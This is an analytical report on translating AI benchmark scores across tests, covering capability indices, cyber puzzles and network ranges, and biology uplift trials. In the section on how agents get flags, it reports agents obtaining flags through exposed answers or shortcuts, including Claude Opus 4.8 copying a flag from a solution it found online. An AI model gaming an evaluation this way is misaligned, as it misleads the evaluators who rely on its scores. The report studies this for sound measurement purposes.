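Because the formula is exponential, an error of only 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast a capability of around 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives 11 weeks for a capability of 4.4 and 17 weeks for 4.5, so rounding may explain the mismatch with their forecast. These weeks are 168 hours long, so 17 of them equal about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

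Later work has repeated the exercise with newer models and different scales. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and has published it only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off the plot and finds that they predict the logarithm of METR's horizon with an R² above 0.99. As with the 0.97 for FrontierMath, how much this fit means depends on the number of models. The analysis forecasts a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the forecast would be hard to check.

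When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, all the values on the plot changed slightly, and the relation to the horizon had to be re-estimated. Neither analysis therefore tests the 2025 formula. A proper test would use new models, with the benchmarks, the capability scale and METR's task set fixed in advance.

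### Where one dimension fails

A shared scale uses only what a test has in common with the other tests on it. Of the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 fit, only Cybench tests hacking, and most of its scores are close to the floor. Mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their capability number therefore measures general capability, much like G in the previous section, and anyone who forecasts an attack score from it is using general capability alone. If the hacking quiz contains extra information about hacking, combining it with 37 other benchmarks averages most of that information away.

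On SWE-bench Verified, the scale's forecast was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, the pattern was reversed. Gemini models scored above their forecasts and several Claude models scored below theirs. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in the table above fits the same pattern, since METR measured 60 minutes and the formula gives 37, but a single model is little evidence.

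These residuals are an example of "Claudiness", a pattern of strong agentic scores and weak vision and mathematics scores. Epoch AI found this pattern as the second component in a principal component analysis of its benchmark data. Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores and is uncorrelated with the other components. The first component captured about half the variation. It is close to a plain average because its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30.

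The five models that score highest on the second component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. That grouping is hard to attribute to chance, even though the component is only borderline significant. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models, which may have made the main dimension look stronger than it is.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, many abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work to improve all of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. Similarly, security knowledge and persistence could produce scores that fall on a neat line even though they are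 separate skills.

In the deep world, a capability estimate from any good set of benchmarks should keep predicting attack scores for future models. In the contingent world, it does so only while developers keep improving everything at once, and a developer who bought a large amount of training data on network attacks would break the relation. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. A direct test would check whether scores on a really unusual benchmark follow the general dimension. But people outside the companies can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

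The first component's dominance may also be fading. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same analysis to successive generations of models on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. This is suggestive at best, because the earlier group had eight models and the later one four. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Krakauer treats the drop as descriptive until there are more data.

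### Adding size or more skills

In 2024, before Epoch's index, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way to translate scores through hidden capabilities, which they called observational scaling laws. They reduced a table of benchmark scores to a few principal components that summarized each model's capabilities, then fitted a curve from the components to scores on a new task. Within a family of models trained in the same way, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so a developer could estimate how a larger model in the family would do on the new task before training it.

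In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns argues that this approach has two weaknesses. Principal components account for all the variation in the scores, including the noise, so they fit the benchmarks in the table better than new ones. And because larger models do better at nearly everything, the main component becomes a proxy for size. The factor models that psychologists use allow for noise but have the same problem with size.

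In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, an AI model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn determine its benchmark scores, apart from measurement error. Separating size from capability removed the dominant factor that had mostly reflected size. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the method also predicted scores on left-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. But it requires each model's size, which the companies behind the strongest models generally keep secret. Those companies could use the method on their own models, but outsiders mostly couldn't.

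Another option is to score each model on several capabilities. An August 2026 extension of Epoch's index uses four and weights them separately for each benchmark. Judging by the benchmarks with the largest weights, the four axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. Written tests of hazardous biology and chemistry helped define the scientific axis, while long tasks with tools defined the agentic one. If that division is right, translating a score from a written quiz to an agentic test means moving between axes, where translation should be least reliable.

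With four axes, a single score doesn't determine a model's position. A given quiz score could come from a model with a lot of knowledge and little agentic skill or from a more balanced one, and the two would perform very differently on a network attack. Telling them apart requires scores on several kinds of test, but the table behind the four-axis index is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker on average. Repeated fits gave different sets of axes until the researchers assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed some older models and the human groups differently on the agentic axis.

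### Choosing the items that predict best

*PACE* avoids the question of how many capabilities there are. For each agentic benchmark, Song and colleagues picked 100 items from a pool of 44,238. They chose some solely by how well the ranking of models on the item matched the ranking on the benchmark, and the rest by combining that match with how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores. The final forecast was a weighted average of the forecasts from the two sets.

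The average held-out error of 3.8 points, described earlier, conceals large differences between the four targets. The last column below applies Dorans's formula for how much uncertainty a prediction removes:

| Agentic benchmark | Task | Average error | Correlation | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions that need web browsing | 5.8 points | 0.78 | 37% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 2.1 points | 0.61 | 21% |
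| SWE-bench Multimodal | The same, with screenshots | 2.2 points | 0.80 | 40% |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests that expose a fault | 5.1 points | 0.78 | 37% |

All four correlations are below 0.866, the minimum Dorans suggests for a concordance. The forecasts were better at ranking, and ranked the stronger of two models higher about 84% of the time.

Each fit used only 13 models to choose many items, so some items could be chosen by chance. Suppose that six of the models pass an item purely by luck. The chance that those six are exactly the six best on the agentic benchmark is 1 in 1,716. Among 44,238 such items, about 26 would separate the strong models from the weak ones perfectly without measuring anything relevant. *PACE* also accepts items that weaker models pass and stronger ones fail, which doubles the number to about 52, or about half of the 100 it needs. Models don't pass real items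 purely by luck, so the true share of lucky items should be lower, but nobody can identify them from the scores alone.

Song and colleagues show this problem with lasso regression, which chooses the items and their weights in a single step. Its average error was 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 on the model left out. The corresponding errors for *PACE* were 2.9 and 3.8, a much smaller gap. Because they chose the items again each time they left out a model, the 3.8 already includes the error from items that predicted well only by chance. It may still be slightly too low, because they also used held-out results to tune the method's settings. They give no error bars for it.

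The chosen items are sometimes puzzling. For SWE-bench Verified, which consists of text and code, 63 of the 100 items came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that nearly all 14 models can already handle ordinary coding questions, so only harder items of another kind separate them. If so, the items track overall strength rather than the particular skill of repairing software. The fact that 25 items predict almost as well as 100 (an average error of 4.0 points) also suggests this. Training a model specifically to repair software might therefore change its predicted score very little.

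Song and colleagues warn that anyone who knows the 100 items can train a model on them and raise its forecast without improving its agentic skill. They suggest keeping the items private or changing them regularly. All four agentic benchmarks used the same harness and three concern software, so the results may not carry over to hacking or biology.

### An objection to learning the scale from the models

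Every method in this section derives its scale from existing models. The ADeLe Team, who promote a rival method, object that this works only if the population of models is stable and the tests are diverse. Factor analysis succeeded in psychology because the structure of human abilities hardly changes between generations and because psychologists spent decades building a diverse set of tests. Neither condition holds for AI. The population of models changes every few months, and the team notes that the data behind Claudiness came mostly from reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

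Their most important point is that the analysis can't find an ability that every model in a generation has, or that none has, because it explains none of the differences between the models' scores. Suppose that completing a long network attack requires the ability to recover from being detected, and that no current model has it. Fitting the scale to current models' scores then can't place that ability on it. When the first model acquires the ability, that model's attack score will depart from the curve without warning.

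The ADeLe Team also criticise the Epoch index because its scale depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, and because a single number can't describe models that are excellent at some things and poor at others. They instead define the capabilities in advance. ADeLe uses 18, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, each with a written guide for rating how much of it a task demands. A model's results on rated tasks give it a profile, which is compared with the demands of a new task. On types of task not used in the fit, the method's AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across 15 models.

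Those figures measure how well the method predicts single answers, not whole scores, so they can't be compared with the errors in this section. Defining capabilities in advance solves the problem of the shifting scale, because a task's demands stay the same whichever models attempt it. It only partly solves the problem of the missing ability. Experts could notice that an attack requires recovering from detection and rate it accordingly, but a new model's profile would still be blank at that level until the model had tried a task that requires it. The published results stop at OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and the team is asking for help with a new version that covers the stronger models and agents released since.

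## Cyber attack: from quizzes and puzzles to simulated networks

The scores for the security quiz and the network attack in the examples so far were invented. Real tests of both kinds exist, as do two kinds in between, and a few testers have run the same models on more than one kind. The real scores are fewer and much less tidy than the invented ones.

### What each kind of test leaves out

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to run. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) uses three sets of them, the largest with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security. A model can answer them all without running a command or trying something else when one fails.

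In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a small practice system. Cybench has 40 of these puzzles, taken from past human competitions. Each one tests a few skills in isolation, and the solver knows that a solution exists. The score usually records only whether the model found the flag, not how.

Other tests use flaws in real software. In CyberGym, the model gets an unfamiliar open-source project and must produce an input that triggers a known flaw. This leaves out what an attacker would do next, and triggering a flaw is much easier than using it to take control of a machine. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on both CyberGym and ExploitBench, which divides the path from reaching a flaw to full control into five tiers. The models solved between 50% and 63% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, but none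 reached either of the top two tiers of ExploitBench.

A network range is the closest of the four to a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts without any passwords and has to get through the network to a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

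Even the simulated network leaves out much of a real attack. The intruder starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore declines to say whether a model that completes the range could attack a well-defended company.

### The scores that exist

Sanz-Gómez, Li and AISI all report numbers for the same models on more than one kind of test. So does Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares a Meta coding model, CWM, with three other open-weight models.

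| Tester | Tests with shared models | Models | Harness | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Quiz, puzzles, practice machines, exploitation tasks | 4 | Simple agent with two tools | 10 per hands-on task, 15 minutes each |
| Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | Quizzes and puzzles; puzzles and ranges | 4 for each pair | One agent for puzzles, another for ranges | 1 per hands-on task |
| Li and colleagues | Puzzles and CyberGym | 6 (3 models, before and after training) | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Up to four hours per task |
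| AISI | Puzzles and a range | At least 3 with published numbers, more on plots | Simple agent | Usually 5 per puzzle and 10 on the range |

None of these testers reports a curve for converting scores from one kind of test to another. The correlations and fitted line below were calculated for this report from their published scores. The scores can't be combined into one larger plot because the scoring rules differ too much. For instance, Meta counts a Cybench puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, while Sanz-Gómez and colleagues allow only one attempt.

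### Quiz scores and hands-on scores

Meta ran all four of its models in the same harness. The quiz is the cyber part of WMDP, and the practice machines come from Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals.

| Model | Quiz | Cybench puzzles solved | Steps completed on practice machines | Exploitation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 17.5% | 54.2% | 8.3% |
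| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 25.0% | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 25.0% | 41.0% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 27.5% | 41.9% | 16.7% |

The model with the highest quiz score solved the fewest puzzles, and the one with the lowest solved the most. Quiz scores have a correlation of −0.79 with puzzles solved, but 0.96 with steps completed on the practice machines.

One possible reason is that Meta told the models what types of weakness the machines had and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the result and let it continue. This split a long attack into short, separate problems, where knowledge may matter more. None of the four models fully broke into any of the ten machines.

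Neither correlation is strong evidence. With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the four columns of scores form six pairs, which makes it more likely that at least one pair correlates strongly by chance. The reversal between quiz and puzzles also depends on small numbers, since the best and worst models on Cybench are only four puzzles apart. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the puzzle, which may have lowered its score.

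Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested a wider mix of models, including two called alias0 and alias1 from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work:

| Model | CyberMetric quiz | SecEval quiz | Cybench puzzles | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% | not given |
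| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | not given | 46% | 50% |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowledge of security doesn't imply the ability to attack, and point out that alias1 scores 89% on a quiz but only 31% on Cybench. That gap alone doesn't show that quizzes are bad predictors of Cybench scores. If every model with 89% on the quiz scored about 31% on Cybench, we could convert that quiz score to a Cybench score very accurately.

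The better evidence is that models with nearly the same quiz score did very differently on the puzzles. Four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but their puzzle scores ranged from 10% to 31%. The model with the best SecEval score solved half as many puzzles as GPT-5, which had the lowest SecEval score. These quizzes are too easy, or too different from the puzzles in content, to rank strong models. They might still separate these models from much weaker ones, which could be enough for a first screen.

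### From puzzles to flaws in real software

Li and colleagues took three open-weight Qwen models and trained them further on coding and security tasks. They tested each one before and after on CyberGym and on three sets of puzzles, which they combined into one score. The puzzle scores before training in this table come from subtracting the reported gains:

| Starting model | Puzzles, before | Puzzles, after | CyberGym, before | CyberGym, after |
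|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.2% | 46.2% | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.5% | 52.2% | 54.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 28.3% | 40.1% | 29.1% | 50.1% |

An ordinary regression on the logits of these six pairs gives

logit CyberGym = 0.41 + 2.10 × logit puzzles

The correlation between the logits is 0.78. For a new model that solves half the puzzles, the line predicts 60% on CyberGym, with a 95% prediction interval from 13% to 94%. A developer would learn almost nothing from that forecast. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the six models form three related pairs, so the points aren't independent.

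A higher puzzle score did not always go with a higher CyberGym score. Before training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved more puzzles than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (33% against 28%) but only a third as many CyberGym tasks. After training, the two were almost level on CyberGym. Under the same training recipe, each point gained on the puzzles went with a gain of about 3.2 points on CyberGym for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 1.8 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 1.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues built and tested the trained models themselves, so an independent repeat would be useful.

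They also looked at two models from other developers, Nex-N2-mini and Ornith 1.5, which both started from the same Qwen model. The Qwen model solved 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench, one of the three puzzle sets, while Ornith solved 23.4% and Nex-N2-mini only 4.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that training for coding doesn't reliably carry over to security puzzles. The drop to 4.8% may partly reflect trouble with the harness instead of lost skill, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Either way, a coding benchmark looks like a poor substitute for a hacking test when a developer has just trained a model heavily on code.

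Score conversion worked much better within CyberGym. Li and colleagues picked 200 of its tasks for routine testing, and for four models the success rate on those 200 was within one percentage point of the rate on all 1,507. They chose the tasks partly to preserve the balance of successes and failures, which may explain some of the agreement, and part of a benchmark should agree closely with the whole anyway.

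### From puzzles to a network range

AISI has the best data for comparing models' scores on puzzles with their success at a long attack. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.5 completed the long attack, The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. GPT-5.4 must have failed all ten of its attempts, because AISI had already run them when it described Mythos Preview as the first model to finish.

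An increase from about 52% to 70% on the puzzles went with an increase from zero to 20% or 30% on the range. These results fit the steep rise expected when success requires many steps in a row, but many other curves would fit them too. Ten runs is also a very small sample. A model with a one-in-four chance of finishing would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

Counting steps gives more information than counting finished attacks. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that comparison, completed 16. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would average about 18 steps. Mythos Preview's higher average may mean that its failures came mostly at a few hard steps late in the attack, though with ten runs the difference could also be luck.

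*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from this range but groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. A curve fitted to steps wouldn't apply to milestones. It also wouldn't apply to a different token budget, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the clearest case of models that score alike on puzzles but differ on a simulated network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's puzzles at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker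 model, on the network. A curve fitted to Claude models to predict network progress from puzzle scores would have overestimated how far both open-weight models would get.

AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it has so few ranges that it treats this as weaker evidence than the puzzle results. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular security skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to adapt its setup to the open-weight models, which may have lowered those models' scores.

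The relationship between puzzle and range scores is less stable in CAIBench. Across the four models with both scores, the correlation is 0.60, but it falls to −0.63 without alias0, the weakest of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved far more puzzles than GPT-5 but completed fewer ranges, though probably only one fewer out of ten.

AISI's puzzles are also getting too easy for the strongest models. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of puzzle that models solve 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend, but nobody can say by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

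The ranges still show differences at that level. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. Both versions have the same name, so someone could easily pair a score from one with a score from the other by mistake.

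By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI shows most of its puzzle and range scores only as plots. If it published the numbers, outsiders could fit a curve relating the two scores, using at least seven models that had the full 100-million-token budget. AISI separately ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, 122 runs in all, which is the right design for linking two ranges.

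### How agents get their flags

All these comparisons treat a flag as proof that the model carried out the attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked this by examining the full record of each attempt. They ran six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles from four suites, with a cost limit of $3 per attempt. Two language models then labelled each step and worked out where the flag first appeared and whether a real attack came before it.

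The agents obtained 1,056 flags. In 72.9% of cases, the record showed a real attack on the target. In another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag by reasoning, without a visible attack, and human reviewers confirmed that the reasoning held up. The remaining 16.2% had neither a recorded attack nor confirmed reasoning. In most of these (151 cases), the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it. Only 17 cases involved a remembered or looked-up answer, which is one form of contamination. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target, found a published solution online and copied the flag from it.

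The labels seem fairly reliable. Security researchers who judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the "real attack" labels and 86.7% of the labels for flags obtained without a real attack. Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler check, searching for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag, but it didn't separate the two groups. It picked out 28% of the real attacks and 29% of the flags obtained without one.

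The share of real attacks differed a lot between suites. The first two columns of numbers below are medians over the six models, and the last multiplies them to estimate how often a run included both a flag and a real attack:

| Suite | Runs that obtained a flag | Flags backed by a real attack | Estimated runs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 74% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 70% |
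| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 22% |

This is why Milner and colleagues argue that flag counts are a poor way to rank suites. InterCode-CTF appears less solvable than Hack The Box by 8 points when all flags count, but by about 19 when only real attacks count. A suite can also look hard without being a good measure of attacking skill. Cybench produced the fewest flags, which makes it look the most demanding, but 31% of them were unsupported, the highest share of the four suites.

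Shortcuts do little harm to a score conversion if they raise every model's puzzle score by the same proportion, and they seem to do roughly that here. Counting only real attacks lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%, and the size of the drop depended far more on the suite than on the model.

But even small differences can change the order of closely matched models. Across all four suites, the rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.60. It was 0.88 on Cybench, despite the many unsupported flags, and −0.06 on Hack The Box, probably because scores there were so high and close together that small corrections changed their order. Differences in flags among the six strongest models on Hack The Box would therefore mostly reflect noise and shortcuts.

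### From a benchmark score to an estimate of risk

A developer ultimately wants to know how much a model would help a real attacker, but there are no paired scores for that. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used expert judgement instead in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

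The researchers described a criminal group attacking a large American company and focused on the stage in which the group creates and installs malicious software. Forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at that stage without AI. The researchers then showed security experts five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve.

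The experts first answered alone, then saw each other's estimates, discussed them for five minutes and revised their answers. A smooth curve drawn through the averages of their final estimates gives the probability of success for each level of puzzle difficulty. The experts estimated a 30% to 35% chance of success for the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench.

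The curve's points are experts' opinions about hypothetical models, though it may look like a curve fitted to real models' results. A tester can check a fitted curve on models left out of the fit, but this curve has no real results to check against. The spread shows how much the experts disagree, not how far their average is from the truth, and adding more models wouldn't narrow it.

The experts disagreed widely, which Murray and colleagues list among their main findings. An estimate of 40% to 65% means that the model adds 15 to 40 percentage points to the baseline. Only seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task. They present the study as a pilot and call for benchmarks that match the stages of an attack more closely.

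The method also needs a reliable estimate of the hardest puzzle a model can solve, which depends on the harness. In the original Cybench study, no model working without help solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. AISI used a custom harness and found that five models from the same period, including some from the Cybench study, reliably solved most puzzles with times of up to 32 minutes.

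SaferAI's later risk models require a further assumption, because developers often publish only a total score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes the conversion for a system that solved 20 of the 42 puzzles in a version of Cybench and had no result for five. Counting those five as failures gives a score of 48%. The method assumes that the system can solve the easiest 48% of the puzzles, and uses the experts' estimate for the hardest puzzle in that range that they assessed.

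Real models don't always follow the order of difficulty. In Meta's tests, three of the four models solved a larger share of the hard Cybench puzzles than of the medium ones, though each of the three solved only one of the eight hard puzzles. The paper calls counting the missing puzzles as failures a conservative assumption. It avoids overstating what the system can do, but it also lowers the estimated risk, which is the dangerous direction to err in for a safety decision.

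## Biology: from written tests to trials with people

A model can carry out a whole simulated attack on a practice network, but not the equivalent in biology, because much of the work is done by hand at a laboratory bench. The most realistic safe test is an uplift trial in which people with little training attempt harmless versions of the work. Several cheaper tests cover parts of that work, but there are so few trials that it is nearly impossible to fit a curve from any of these tests to trial results.

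### From multiple choice to the laboratory bench

The biology part of WMDP, the quiz on hazardous knowledge, has 1,273 questions with four options each. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that scored 85.2% but doesn't write text and only assigns probabilities to the options. That model couldn't give a novice instructions, so a high WMDP score is compatible with no uplift.

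The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more practical. A typical question describes an experiment and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. The model has to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so a blind guess is right at most about one time in 16. LAB-Bench covers a wider range of biology research skills, and its questions usually have one right option.

Both tests leave out the person asking for help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that experts write these questions in technical language. A novice may not know which details to mention, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

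Longer computer tasks, such as coding and experimental design, also test persistence. They still leave out physical skills like keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

### Novices and models on the same tests

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran an uplift trial entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices used either the internet alone or the internet and several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

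Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

They also ran models alone on the same benchmarks, which makes this one of the few studies to compare uplift directly with benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
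| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

Novices using the models scored about half as high as the models alone on one benchmark and more than twice the models' average on another, so a model's own score did not determine how well a novice did with it. The last row is the least reliable, because a few participants found some of the questions posted online. Only ten people took the written tests, so their personal habits could also have influenced these results.

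Uplift disappeared on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave everyone the key research paper, which left little for a model to find. They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the novices' prompt. Uplift therefore depends on what people have without the model, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

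### A randomised trial in a physical laboratory

Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless substitute materials.

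Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Those with language models could switch freely between the latest ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

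The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On the separate tasks, the group with models was ahead on four out of five, but none of the differences was statistically significant:

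| Task | Difference in success rate, in points | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that access helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

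They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls the pattern a positive trend. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead.

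### What the written scores suggested

According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, while virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Both models were available in the trial. Anyone taking these scores at face value would have expected the novices to have better-than-expert advice, and far more of them to succeed than did.

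Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected a large effect. In a companion survey, they forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%. We can't tell how much the forecasters relied on written scores, so this is only a rough test of what those scores can predict.

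The forecast greatly overestimated how many people would succeed. At the predicted rate of 27%, about 21 people in the group with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The predicted gap of 15 percentage points is also well outside the trial's 95% interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points. But the predicted ratio, 27/12 or 2.25, is inside the interval for the ratio. The trial therefore contradicts the predicted uplift if uplift means the difference between the two success rates, but not if it means their ratio. Anyone fitting a curve would have to choose between these measures first.

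### Two readings of the null result

One reading is that models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. In the DNA task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without models. People who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both the group with models and the group without them named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

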